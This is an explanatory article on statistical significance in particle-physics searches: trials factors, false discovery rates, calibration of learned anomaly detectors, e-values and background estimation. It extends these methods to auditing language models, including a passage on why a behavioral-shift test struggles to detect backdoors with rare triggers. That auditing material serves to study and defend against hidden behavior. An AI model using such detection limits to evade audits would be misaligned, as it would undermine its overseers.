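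The trials factor follows from dividing the bound by the local p-value. For a large local significance $Z$, the local p-value is roughly $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,e^{-Z^2/2}/Z$ if deficits count as well as excesses. Counting only excesses halves both probabilities and leaves their ratio unchanged. With $c=Z^2$, the exponentials cancel, and

$$\text{trials factor}\approx 1+\mathcal{N}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,Z = 1+7.0\,Z .$$

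| Local significance | Trials factor | Global p-value | Global significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 22 | 0.030 | 1.9 sigma |
| 4 sigma | 29 | 0.0009 | 3.1 sigma |
| 5 sigma | 36 | 0.00001 | 4.3 sigma |

The trials factor is larger than the 5.58 regions and grows with the significance, because the mass of a stronger excess can be measured more precisely, so the range contains more distinguishable masses. The correction still reduces the significance by less as the excess gets stronger, from 1.1 sigma at the top of the table to 0.7 at the bottom, because p-values fall so steeply at high significance.

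Gross and Vitells checked their formula against about a million simulated searches and found excellent agreement for large excesses. Ananiev and Read (2022), in *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor*, ran a million more and counted an average of 4.307 upcrossings, consistent with the original 4.34. They warn that the bound can be far too cautious for excesses below about 3 sigma. The scan must also use closely spaced masses, because a coarse scan skips some upcrossings.

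### How the signal model changes the correction

The trials factor depends on the width of the peak as well as the range searched. Many small fluctuations can look like narrow peaks, but they average out in a search for broad ones. A common rule of thumb estimates the trials factor by dividing the range by the width of the peak. In their simulations, Grosso and colleagues find this estimate about right at 3 sigma but too low by a third at 5 sigma.

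ATLAS's two-photon search had a large trials factor partly because it covered 200 to 2,000 GeV with a mass resolution of 2 to 13 GeV. It also scanned the width of the peak, from zero to 10% of the mass. Allowing the width to vary raised the local significance at 750 GeV from 2.9 sigma, for a narrow peak, to 3.9 sigma. Gross and Vitells extended their method to such two-dimensional scans by replacing the number of upcrossings with the number of separate areas above the level, minus the number of holes in them.

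Leaving part of this freedom out of the calculation can make an excess look much stronger than it is. In 2021, Crivellin and colleagues combined several ATLAS and CMS searches and reported evidence for a particle of about 151 GeV, at 5.1 sigma local and 4.8 sigma global. Fowlie (2021), in *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"*, noticed that they had fitted a separate signal size in each of six channels but calculated the significance as if they had fitted only one. Six adjustable sizes can fit random fluctuations much more closely than one can. Fowlie calculated corrected values of 4.1 sigma local and 3.5 sigma global, and confirmed them with 100,000 simulations of a simplified version of the search.

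### Why physicists ask for 5 sigma

The 5 sigma convention dates from a time when nobody could calculate a trials factor for a single result. Grosso and colleagues trace it to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who wanted to know why so many reported particles had failed to reappear. At the time, physicists looked for new particles as bumps in histograms, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. About 135 of these would reach 3 sigma by chance and about three would reach 4 sigma, while a 5 sigma fluctuation would occur about once in 35 years. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly 5 sigma and told experimenters to treat anything less as a reason to repeat the experiment.

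Rosenfeld also warned that enthusiastic experimenters could make a fluctuation of 2 or 3 sigma look like 4 or 5 through choices they made after seeing the data. The physicist Gerald Lynch's program GAME tested for this by hiding a real histogram among a hundred simulated ones that contained no signal. The first experimenter to use it judged two of the simulated histograms significant and dismissed all the others, including the real one.

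Physicists still apply the 5 sigma threshold to the local significance, even though they can now calculate the global one. Grosso and colleagues propose applying it to the global significance instead. ATLAS's Higgs result would pass, with a global significance of 5.1 sigma. CMS's result from the same year would fall short on its own, because a trials factor of about 12 reduces its local significance of 5.0 sigma to a global significance of about 4.5 sigma.

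Cowan questions the threshold itself, because it has to allow for the harm of a false announcement, the implausibility of some claims and possible errors in the background estimate, none of which a p-value measures. However carefully physicists count the places searched, a 3 sigma excess can vanish if they have underestimated the uncertainty in the background several-fold. Cowan would rather treat these questions separately. He thinks that, with a reasonable look-elsewhere correction, chance stops being a believable explanation at closer to 3 sigma.

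### What counts as elsewhere

Every global p-value depends on which places the analysts choose to include. Even the narrowest choice, the range scanned in one distribution, is partly arbitrary. ATLAS also calculated its Higgs significance for a range of 110 to 150 GeV, roughly the masses that earlier results had not excluded. The trials factor fell from about 100 to about 34, and the global significance rose from 5.1 to 5.3 sigma. Grosso and colleagues prefer to include masses that earlier experiments excluded at the usual 95% confidence level, because a strong new signal there would still persuade most physicists to claim a discovery.

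A broader definition includes all the related analyses that an experiment runs, and the broadest includes everything done at a laboratory. Grosso and colleagues compare the views of a graduate student who has one analysis, the leader of a search program and the laboratory's director. A 3 sigma excess may excite the student but be routine to the director. No one formally corrects for all the analyses at a laboratory. Fowlie adds that choices of dataset and statistical test, which the data may have influenced, create look-elsewhere effects that nobody can calculate.

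This uncertainty matters much more for a weak excess than for a strong one. Multiplying ATLAS's global p-value for the Higgs boson by 1,000 would still leave a significance of 3.6 sigma. Multiplying the global p-value for the 750 GeV excess by just 10 would reduce its significance from 2.1 sigma to 0.9. Cowan therefore thinks an exact correction is not worth great effort and recommends reporting the local p-value with an approximate global one. Grosso and colleagues want every global p-value to come with a statement of what was scanned and why.

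Some searches are designed to cover a very large number of places. CDF, an experiment at the Tevatron collider near Chicago, sorted its collisions into 399 groups according to the particles they produced and scanned 5,036 mass distributions. ATLAS sorted its collisions into 704 classes, kept 686 and scanned two quantities in each. A similar CMS search called MUSiC covers hundreds of classes.

All three experiments correct for this by repeating the full procedure on simulated background. MUSiC does so in two stages. It first uses simulations to find, for each distribution, the probability of an excess as large as the observed one anywhere in that distribution. It then takes the smallest of these probabilities and uses simulations of all the distributions together to find how often chance produces one as small. This accounts for any overlap between tests that the simulations reproduce, without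 requiring a formula for the overlap. However, the correction is only as accurate as the simulated background, and the computation required grows with the number of distributions. Searches that learn from the data where to look require even more computation, because each repetition includes the learning.

### Any false alarm, or a small share of false alarms

The Bonferroni correction and the simulations used in general searches limit the probability of even one false alarm, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. This makes sense when a single false alarm would mean announcing a particle that does not exist. With hundreds of tests, though, the threshold becomes so strict that many real effects miss it.

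An alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among the flagged results. If an analyst flags 20 results and one is false, the share is 5%. Geneticists routinely use this criterion when they test millions of DNA variants for links to a disease.

The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The analyst sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

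$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{N}\,\alpha,$$

and flags the first $k$ results. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below $\alpha$ if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version allows any kind of dependence.

Grosso and colleagues compare the methods on a simulated search of 50 classes of events, 10 of which contain a signal, with $\alpha=0.05$. Bonferroni requires a p-value below $0.05/50=0.001$, and in one simulated search five classes passed, all with real signals. The sixth-smallest p-value, 0.0035, failed Bonferroni but was below the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for its rank, $6\times0.001=0.006$. The seventh, 0.0079, was just above its threshold of 0.007. Both of these classes also contained real signals.

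Over 3,000 simulated searches, Bonferroni found an average of 3.4 of the 10 signals and raised at least one false alarm in 4% of searches. Benjamini–Hochberg found an average of 4.9 signals. About 4% of what it flagged was false alarms, but 22% of searches had at least one. With no correction for the number of classes, 85% of searches had a false alarm.

### Screening, then confirmation

The better method depends on what happens to a flagged result. Grosso and colleagues argue that a search with no particular signal in mind should be used for screening and never support a claim of discovery by itself. They propose flagging anything above 3 sigma global significance. Physicists would then choose a specific signal suggested by the anomaly and test for it on new data, with a global threshold of 5 sigma. A false alarm in the first step would only lead to unnecessary follow-up work.

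The second step needs new data because the anomaly was chosen in the first step for being large. Testing it again on the same events would count the same fluctuation twice. In the new test, the mass and type of signal are already fixed or nearly fixed, so the trials factor is close to 1. The later searches near 750 GeV could serve as such a test, even though ATLAS's 2.1 sigma would not have reached the proposed threshold for screening.

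Grosso and colleagues add that a screening method should identify where the anomaly is and how much of it could come from errors in the background model. Otherwise physicists could waste the second step investigating flaws in their simulations.

CrowdStrike's list of 121 wordings can also serve as a screening step. A follow-up that tested only the Tibet wording, on newly generated answers, would need no correction for the other 120. If the true rates are 27.2% with the wording and 19% without it, and the answers are independent, about 1,300 new answers of each kind should give a 5 sigma difference. The total of about 2,600 is less than a tenth of the 30,250 answers in the original study.

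## A simulated collider study: significance when the search adapts to the data

A trials factor is easiest to calculate when the analyst can list the places searched, such as 121 wordings or 350 masses. With a classifier trained on the data, the analyst has no such list. The classifier can pick out any combination of features where the data exceed the background by chance, and training favors the combinations with the largest excess. Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025), in *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, measured how much this distorts p-values and what is lost in correcting them.

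A p-value is calibrated if, when there is no signal, it falls below 0.05 in 5% of searches, below 0.01 in 1%, and so on. To check this, Hein and colleagues ran each type of search many times on simulated data with no signal and counted how often small p-values appeared.

### Choosing and testing on the same events

Their simplest search used a grid. Each simulated dataset contained 25,000 events, and each event was a pair of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. They divided each number's range from −2 to 2 into five parts, which made 25 bins, and picked the bin with the highest ratio of observed to expected events. They then calculated a p-value for that bin as if they had chosen it in advance.

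When they picked the bin and tested it on the same events, the p-values were much too small. With 25 independent bins, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is $1-0.95^{25}$, or 72%. The false-alarm rate in this search is somewhat lower, because the bin with the highest ratio often has few events and is not the one with the smallest p-value. So far this is the ordinary look-elsewhere effect, with a known number of places to look.

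Hein and colleagues then replaced the grid with two classifiers, a small neural network and a set of boosted decision trees. As in the second ATLAS search, they trained the classifiers to distinguish the data from a background template. They set a threshold that 10% or 1% of the template passed and tested whether more of the data passed than expected. They compared three ways of using the data, and the results followed the same pattern as for the grid.

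| Events used for the p-value | Share of data available for training | Share of data scored | p-values with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training events themselves | 100% | 100% | Much too small |
| A separate half | 50% | 50% | Calibrated |
| Each fifth in turn, after training on the other four | 80% | 100% | In between |

The last method is five-fold cross-validation, which ATLAS used in its first two-jet search. Its p-values can be too small even though it never scores an event with a classifier trained on that event.

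### Why the folds are not independent

The error comes from adding the counts from the five parts, or folds, as if they were independent. A simplified case with two folds shows why they are not. Suppose there is no signal and the data fall into 25 equally full bins. The analyst finds the best bin in each half of the data and tests it on the other half.

In 24 searches out of 25, the two halves have different best bins, and neither test finds a large excess. In the other search, the same bin is best in both halves. The largest excess among 25 bins averages about 2 sigma, so this bin has an excess of about 2 sigma in each half, and the two combine to 2.8 sigma. About 4% of searches therefore average 2.8 sigma, a level that chance should produce in only 0.3% of them.

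With more than two folds, the training sets also overlap. Any two training sets share three quarters of their events with five folds and eight ninths with ten, so the classifiers tend to learn the same fluctuations. Hein and colleagues tried two, five and ten folds, and the miscalibration grew with the number of folds.

### Overfitting as a look-elsewhere effect

A trained network and a threshold select one region of the data, much like one bin of the grid. If the analyst had fixed the network's settings in advance, the region's p-value would be calibrated. But training adjusts the settings to separate the data from the template as well as possible, and some of that separation comes from chance differences between these samples, which machine-learning researchers call overfitting. Treating the p-value as calibrated anyway is the same error as picking the highest bump in a spectrum and quoting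 its local p-value, because in both cases chance fluctuations determine which region to test and then count as evidence.

If these are the same error, a remedy for overfitting should also improve the p-values. Hein and colleagues tested this with early stopping. They trained the network on half of the training events and checked it against the other half after each pass. After ten passes without improvement, they stopped training and restored the best version. On the simple two-number data, early stopping reduced the miscalibration when they scored the network on its own training events, and removed it completely when they used cross-validation.

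Early stopping made almost no difference to the decision trees under cross-validation. A tree sorts events into groups and scores each group by the share of its training events that came from the data. If a group should contain 100 events from the data and 100 from the template, but by chance contains 120 from the data, the tree scores it 0.55 instead of 0.50. This happens even if the tree's cuts are random and training stops after a single tree, so limiting the number of trees doesn't remove the fluctuations from the scores. Hein and colleagues think this is the main reason for the difference between trees and networks, though the two differ in other ways that could contribute.

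### The cost in sensitivity

Splitting the data gives reliable p-values but weakens the search, because the classifier learns from only half the events and the test counts only the other half. Hein and colleagues measured this loss on simulated collisions from a public dataset made for the LHC Olympics contest. Each search used 120,000 events in the signal region, described by four jet features, and a template of the same size. With no signal, the miscalibration was worse than on the simpler data, probably because four features allow more fluctuations than two.

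They then added signal events from a 3.5 TeV particle, ran each search ten times for each amount of signal, and used the results of the background-only searches to correct the p-values. Classifiers trained on all the data were best at recognizing the signal, and those trained on half were worst. Early stopping made the network less sensitive in every case. It usually restored a version from the first ten passes through the training data, but the network sometimes began to recognize the signal only around the 40th.

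Using all the data for both training and scoring might therefore give the most sensitive search, if its p-values can be corrected. They could not be corrected for the trees or for the network without early stopping, because some of the calculated p-values were exactly zero. Hein and colleagues favor cross-validation as a compromise, because it loses less sensitivity than splitting and its p-values need only a small correction.

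### Calibrating a search that learns

The most direct correction is to repeat the whole search, including the training, on simulated background. ATLAS used the same method for the 750 GeV excess, but without the training step. Grosso and colleagues call this the gold standard because, with an accurate simulation, it gives exact p-values while using all the data for both training and scoring.

However, Gross and Vitells's shortcut does not apply, because it relies on a formula that generally does not hold for results from trained classifiers. Reaching 5 sigma therefore takes about 10 million repetitions. With 60 networks per signal region, as in the first ATLAS search, each region would require training 600 million networks. Three sigma is more manageable, since 10,000 repetitions would produce about 13 results at least that strong by chance.

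A permutation test needs no simulation when a search compares two samples, such as data and a template, or answers from two models. The analyst shuffles the labels that record which sample each item came from and reruns the search, many times over. Each rerun has to include the full training, as Amram (2026) specifies in *ML-based Model Agnostic Searches in Particle Physics*. If both samples come from the same distribution, the real labels are one of many equally probable arrangements, so a real result that ranks in the top 1% of the shuffled results has a p-value of 0.01.

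Statisticians call this property exchangeability. It fails if, for example, the template comes from an imperfect simulation. Shuffling the labels spreads the simulation's errors evenly across both samples, so the samples differ more under the real labels than under shuffled ones, even if there is no signal.

The shuffle must also suit the data. In CrowdStrike's study, some coding tasks probably lead to insecure code more often than others, so answers to different tasks are not exchangeable. But if no wording has any effect, the 605 answers to a single task (121 wordings, five answers each) are exchangeable. An analyst could shuffle the wordings within each task and record the largest excess for any wording after each shuffle. Comparing the largest excess in the real data with those from the shuffles would give a global p-value that accounts for both the similarity of answers to the same task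 and the number of wordings.

### Conformal p-values

Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, calibrate the scores of individual events. The analyst sets aside $n$ background events that played no part in the training and scores them. An event with score $s$ then has the conformal p-value

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\text{number of the } n \text{ events with a score of at least } s}{n+1}.$$

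If 4 of 999 background events score at least as high as the new event, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the new event is also background and is exchangeable with the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It therefore gets a p-value of 0.005 or less at most 0.5% of the time. This holds for any classifier and any number $n$ of background events. However, the p-value cannot be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, so a single event would need about 3.5 million background events to reach 5 sigma.

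The method can also check exchangeability, because the p-values of real background events should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Araz and Spannowsky tried it on the LHC Olympics data, with background events from the sidebands and test events from the signal region. The classifier's scores were correlated with the two-jet mass, so the background in the signal region got p-values that were too small. This produced an apparent excess of about 46 sigma, none of it due to signal. Reweighting the sideband events to correct for the difference between the regions removed the excess. Hein and colleagues did not face this problem because they drew the template from the same background as the data.

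### E-values and repeated looks

The methods above assume that the analyst collects the data and then tests them once. An auditor of a language model may ask questions, look at the answers, and then decide what to ask next and whether to continue. If the auditor checks an ordinary p-value after every answer and stops when it falls below 0.05, the test is not valid, because with enough answers the p-value will eventually fall that low even if nothing is wrong with the model. The effect is small at 5 sigma because the highest significance reached by chance grows extremely slowly as data accumulate, as Grosso and colleagues note.

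E-values avoid the problem. An e-value is a quantity $E$ that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true:

$$\mathbb{E}[E\mid H_0]\le 1.$$

Such a quantity has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being 20 or more, because a higher chance would raise its average above 1. Rejecting the null hypothesis when $E\ge 1/\alpha$ therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$.

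A likelihood ratio is an e-value if both hypotheses are fixed in advance. In the earlier calculation for CrowdStrike's Tibet wording, each program multiplied the likelihood ratio by a factor that depended on whether it was vulnerable. If the true rate is the 19% baseline, that factor averages

$$0.19\times\frac{0.272}{0.19}+0.81\times\frac{0.728}{0.81}=0.272+0.728=1.$$

Statisticians often describe this as betting. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if that hypothesis were true. Each answer multiplies the capital by its factor, so after $t$ answers the capital is $M_t=E_1E_2\cdots E_t$. Under the null hypothesis, each factor averages at most 1 whatever happened before, so no rule for choosing the bets or for stopping can make the average final capital exceed 1.

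One possible rule is to stop as soon as the capital reaches $1/\alpha$. If the capital ever reached that level with a probability greater than $\alpha$, this rule would give an average above 1, which is impossible. Therefore

$$P(M_t \text{ ever reaches } 1/\alpha\mid H_0)\le\alpha,$$

a result known as Ville's inequality. The auditor can check the capital after every answer, stop at any time, or collect more answers after an inconclusive result, all without a correction.

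This freedom requires moderately more answers. If the Tibet wording really raises the rate to 27.2%, and the 19% baseline is exact, the capital typically grows by about 2% per answer and takes about 150 answers to reach 20. Reaching the equivalent of 5 sigma, a capital of about 3.5 million, takes about 760 answers, compared with about 570 for an ordinary test with the number of answers fixed in advance.

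### Many places require divided stakes

Ville's inequality covers repeated looks at one bet but not picking the best of many. Suppose the auditor bets on 121 wordings separately, starting with a capital of 1 for each. Reporting only the most successful bet ignores the losses on the others, and the highest capital can average well above 1 even if no wording has any effect.

The solution is to divide a single unit of capital among the wordings before seeing any answers. If the shares $w_i$ add up to 1, then

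$$E=\sum_i w_iE_i$$

averages at most 1, even if the bets are correlated. With equal shares, one successful bet has to multiply its stake by 20 × 121 = 2,420 to bring the total to 20 without help from the others. This is close to a Bonferroni correction. An auditor who already suspected the Tibet wording could give it a tenth of the capital, and its stake would then have to grow only 200-fold. Choosing the shares afterward would defeat the purpose, since the auditor could give everything to the winner. Grosso and colleagues see an advantage in this requirement, because it forces analysts to state in advance what counts as elsewhere.

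An auditor can also move a single pool of capital from one wording to another, using all the earlier answers to decide where to bet next. The test is valid as long as the auditor places each bet before seeing the answer and keeps the losses in the total. A high total is evidence that at least one of the wordings has an effect, but it does not by itself show which one.

Grosso and colleagues caution that the most powerful e-values are designed for a specific alternative hypothesis, and an auditor who does not know the behavior has no such hypothesis. Two groups have dealt with this by learning what to bet on as the answers arrive.

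### Detecting a change in a model's behavior

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test whether a model has changed since an earlier evaluation. The old and new versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring program gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, for example for how toxic it is. A small neural network $\phi$ learns from all the earlier scores how the two versions differ. If the next answers score $b$ and $b'$, the capital is multiplied by

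$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the amount of change the auditor is willing to tolerate. With $\epsilon=0$ and no change in behavior, $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ have the same average, so the factor averages 1. Overfitting cannot cause false alarms here, because the network always bets on answers it has not yet trained on. If the average of $\phi(b)-\phi(b')$ is no more than $\epsilon$, the factor averages at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^{\epsilon}$, which is never above 1.

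Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during the process. They ran the toxicity test 48 times on each version, with up to 2,000 prompts per run and a 5% limit on false alarms. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more.

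To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself in 24 runs. They also ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, an ordinary test for a difference between two samples, after every batch of 25 prompts. It gave two false alarms in 24 runs for two of the three models, while the betting test gave one for one model and none for the others. These counts are too small to show a difference between the tests by themselves, but they are consistent with the theory.

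Some changes are harmless, so Richter and colleagues also set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to the difference caused by changing the settings that control how randomly Llama 3 picks its words. The test still detected all five versions of the model that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as translation and writing code.

Richter and colleagues note that the test is not designed for backdoors. Under the formula, the capital grows slowly when the trigger is rare. Suppose the two versions differ only when a trigger is present, and one prompt in 1,000 contains it. The network's output always lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so $\phi(b)-\phi(b')$ averages less than 0.001. The capital then takes more than 3,000 prompts on average to reach 20, even if the network bets on the right scores from the start. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, reaching 20 takes more than 3 million prompts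 on average.

### Choosing the next question

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let the auditor decide which prompts to test. Their null hypothesis is that the model's accuracy is at least a threshold $q$ in every group that makes up 5% or more of inputs. Without a minimum size, a single wrong answer would count as a group with zero accuracy. The auditor chooses a group, draws a question from it, and bets that the model's accuracy in that group is below $q$.

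Early bets often lose because the auditor has not yet found a weak group. The most successful version of the method therefore divides the initial capital, in shares fixed in advance, among bets that start at the first question, the second, the third and so on. Losses on early questions then do not reduce the stakes of bets that start later. The method also uses the answers so far to adjust how low an accuracy it bets on.

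Zhou and colleagues tested this on 448 difficult science questions. They simulated which answers were right, so they knew where the failures were. The threshold was 85%, and in the most severe case the simulated model got only 25–40% of chemistry questions right. Without access to the questions' subjects, the auditor used neural networks to predict from the text which questions the model would get wrong, and retrained them after every answer.

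In 100 simulated audits per setting, with at most 250 questions per audit, this auditor found the failures much more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. An auditor given the failure's location could finish in 15 to 25 questions.

They also audited a real system that extracts information about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, 11 of which fell below the 83% threshold. The auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency.

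To declare that a model has passed, Zhou and colleagues test a second null hypothesis, that the auditor will settle on failing groups within a set number of questions, such as 40. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this hypothesis before the auditor has asked that many questions, because it might still find a failure. Auditors with fixed plans frequently passed models that did have a failure, so a pass is weak evidence that a model has no failures unless the auditor is good at finding them.

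A trigger would usually fall far below the 5% minimum in ordinary traffic. An auditor who writes the prompts can make a rare condition common in the test, and Zhou and colleagues accept that a failure found this way may affect less than 5% of real inputs. That is acceptable in a search for triggers, but the auditor still has to think of the condition. The test also requires marking each answer right or wrong, which is difficult when the auditor does not know the hidden behavior.

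## An unexplained excess in CMS data: estimating the background

A trials factor or calibration cannot correct for a wrong background prediction. In March 2026, Mikuni and Nachman reported in *Searching for Anomalies with Foundation Models* that a large neural network had picked out collisions in public CMS data that known physics did not seem to explain. This excess may or may not be due to an error in the background prediction, which passed its checks elsewhere but failed in the signal region.

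The network is the largest of three versions of OmniLearned (Bhimji, Harris and colleagues, 2025), a foundation model, meaning a network trained once on a very large dataset and then reused for many tasks. It was trained on more than a billion jets to sort them into 200 classes. Some classes represent known particles such as the top quark, and others represent generic decays into two, three or four streams of energy. Mikuni and Nachman calculate a jet's anomaly score by dividing the total probability the network assigns to the generic decays by the total probability it assigns to an ordinary jet, the kind that a single quark or gluon produces.

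Bhimji and colleagues had used the small and medium versions to rediscover the top quark. The jets with the highest scores formed a bump at the top quark's mass, above a smooth curve fitted to the sidebands. When Mikuni and Nachman repeated the exercise with the large version, the bump was much weaker, partly because the sideband below it had an unexpected shape that the smooth curve could not fit. They needed a better prediction of the background to find out whether the shape meant anything.

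### Three common predictions and how they fail

Physicists can estimate the background by simulating what known processes produce and how the detector responds. The estimate is reliable only if the simulation is accurate for the events the search selects. Simulation works well for top quarks, but ordinary jets are harder to simulate, and an anomaly score keeps only the most unusual of them. Mikuni and Nachman did not trust simulated ordinary jets under such a selection. For an auditor of language models, the closest equivalent to a simulation is a reference model.

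The ATLAS and CMS two-jet searches estimate the background by fitting a smooth curve to the sidebands, which needs no simulation. This method assumes that the background follows a simple curve through the signal region and that the sidebands contain little signal. A curve that is too rigid leaves false excesses, while one that is too flexible can fit a real signal as if it were background. The fit also fails if the selection creates a kink in the background.

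CATHODE, one of the methods in the CMS two-jet search, interpolates many features at once. A network learns from sideband events how the features depend on the two-jet mass, then generates artificial background events at the masses in the signal region. A classifier compares these with the real events there. CWoLa needs features that barely change with mass, but *Accurate and robust methods for direct background estimation in resonant anomaly detection* (2024) explains that CATHODE only needs them to change smoothly. If the features change abruptly, or the network learns them badly, the classifier can flag the network's errors as a signal.

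In simulated tests with one type of signal, *Classifying Anomalies THrough Outer Density Estimation (CATHODE)* (2021) reports nearly the same performance as with a perfect background template. In *Isolating Unisolated Upsilons with Anomaly Detection in CMS Open Data* (2025), physicists used the method on real data to look for a known particle, the upsilon, in collisions where other debris usually hides it. The method raised the significance of the upsilon's peak from 1.6 to 6.4 sigma.

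### The ABCD method

The ABCD method predicts a background from three counts. Suppose each event has two jets, and each jet either passes or fails a cut on its anomaly score. Both jets pass in region A, only the first passes in B, only the second passes in C, and neither passes in D. If the two results are independent in the background, the ratio of passes to failures for the first jet is the same whatever the second jet does. Therefore $N_A/N_C=N_B/N_D$, and

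$$N_A=\frac{N_B\,N_C}{N_D}.$$

With 600 events in B, 1,000 in C and 10,000 in D, the predicted background in A is 600 × 1,000/10,000 = 60. If A actually contains 95 events, the excess is 35. The three counts also fluctuate by chance, and *A new correlation coefficient between categorical, ordinal and interval variables* (2018) notes that ordinary error propagation applies because they are statistically independent. The relative uncertainty is

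$$\frac{\sigma_A}{N_A}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{600}+\frac{1}{1{,}000}+\frac{1}{10{,}000}}=5.3\%,$$

or about 3 events.

*Improvement and generalization of ABCD method with Bayesian inference* (2024) gives two conditions for the method: the signal appears only in A, and the two variables are independent in the background. Breaking the first condition usually hides a signal. If 50 signal events fall in B and another 50 in C, the predicted background in A rises from 60 to 68, so any excess shrinks by 8 events.

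If the second assumption fails, the estimate can produce a false signal. Suppose the background is a mixture of two kinds of event, and the two jets are independent within each kind. Each jet passes 1% of the time in common events and 20% in unusual ones.

| Background events | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 common events | 10 | 990 | 990 | 98,010 |
| 1,000 unusual events | 40 | 160 | 160 | 640 |
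| All events | 50 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 98,650 |

The formula predicts 13 events in A, but there are 50, an excess of about 10 sigma with no signal present. The two jets are correlated in the mixture, because an event with one passing jet is more likely to be of the unusual kind, whose other jet also tends to pass. The same false excess could appear in an audit that mixes different kinds of prompts.

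Top quarks cause this problem in the CMS data because they usually come in pairs and so produce events with two unusual jets. Mikuni and Nachman therefore used the ABCD formula only for ordinary jets and simulated the other processes.

Some physicists train their scores to be independent. *ABCDisCo* (2020) measures dependence with distance correlation, which is zero only if two variables are independent. Ordinary correlation can also be zero when one variable determines the other, as with $x$ and $x^2$ when $x$ is spread evenly around zero. *Online-compatible Unsupervised Non-resonant Anomaly Detection* (2021) trains two autoencoders to give independent scores. A single autoencoder separated signal from background better, but it provided no way to predict how much background it would select.

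### Validation regions

Physicists check a background prediction in a validation region, a part of the data that resembles the signal region but should contain little signal. They predict the background there using the same method as in the signal region, then compare the prediction with the actual count. Any disagreement indicates how far off the prediction may be in the signal region.

ATLAS did this in *Search for pairs of muons with small displacements in pp collisions* (2023). It extended the ABCD method to three variables: the distance by which each of two muon tracks misses the collision point, and the muons' combined mass. ATLAS compared predictions with data in several validation regions, leaving out regions that might contain signal, and assigned the background a 40% uncertainty. In *Search for long-lived particles produced in pp collisions* (2018), ATLAS instead removed the events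 closest to the border of region A, recalculated the prediction and used the largest change as the uncertainty.

A validation region tests the prediction only where physicists are not looking for a signal, so it cannot rule out an error that appears only among the most anomalous events.

### The mismatch in the signal region

Mikuni and Nachman used CMS collisions from 2016 with two energetic wide jets, each with a mass above 55 GeV. They set the cut on the anomaly score so that both jets passed in 0.2% of events, which left about 1,000 events in region A. They also divided the data by whether both jets appeared to contain two streams of energy, and fitted the resulting eight regions together. The fit included uncertainties in the jet measurements, the theory and the number of simulated events, and an extra 50% uncertainty in the rates of several less common processes.

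They began with the small version of OmniLearned, and the prediction worked. Ordinary jets made up 97.5% of events before the selection but only 25–30% in region A. Top-quark pairs became the most common process there, with a significance well above 10 sigma. The predicted masses matched the data.

The large version has about 250 times as many parameters but was trained on the same data. Mikuni and Nachman tested the ABCD formula on simulated ordinary jets, and it again predicted region A correctly within the statistical uncertainty. But in the real data, the prediction failed for events in which both jets had two streams of energy, and an unexpected structure appeared at a jet mass of around 130 GeV. They generated 500 artificial datasets from the fitted background to see how large a disagreement chance would produce. The disagreement in the real data was typical of chance for the small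 version but unusually large for the large one.

The data and the prediction agreed almost perfectly in the regions outside A because the fit adjusts the number of ordinary jets there to match the data. This agreement is therefore not independent support for the prediction.

To measure the excess, Mikuni and Nachman needed a shape for the possible signal, so they used simulated pairs of Higgs bosons, which have a mass of about 125 GeV each. Adding this signal improved the fit, with a significance of 3.30 sigma. The significance rose to 3.84 sigma when they separated out events whose second jet was heavier than 90 GeV, and to 4.25 sigma when they also required signs of a bottom quark in at least one jet.

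The excess cannot be ordinary Higgs pairs. The Standard Model predicts less than one such event in the selected data, and the fit needed about 4,000 times the predicted rate, a rate that other searches have excluded. Mikuni and Nachman used Higgs pairs only as a stand-in for an unknown signal with similar masses.

When they replaced OmniLearned's score with that of a CMS classifier for particles that decay into two bottom quarks, the significance fell to about 1 sigma. Only 20–30% of the events OmniLearned selected also passed the new cut, so the two classifiers mostly selected different collisions. The excess might come from jets with a different internal structure, or it might depend on some quirk of the large network.

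### Sculpting

The ATLAS two-jet search guarded against sculpting, in which a selection creates a false bump by passing a larger fraction of background events at some masses than at others. Suppose five neighboring mass ranges contain 10,000, 8,000, 6,400, 5,120 and 4,096 background events. A selection that passes 1% of events in every range leaves 100, 80, 64, 51 and 41, counts that still fall smoothly. If it instead passes 1.5% in the middle range, 96 events remain there rather than 64, a false excess of 4 sigma.

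Anomaly scores are prone to this, as CMS found when its autoencoder favored high two-jet masses. *Intro to Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics* (Amram, 2024) notes that training a score to ignore mass can be difficult when other features are closely related to mass.

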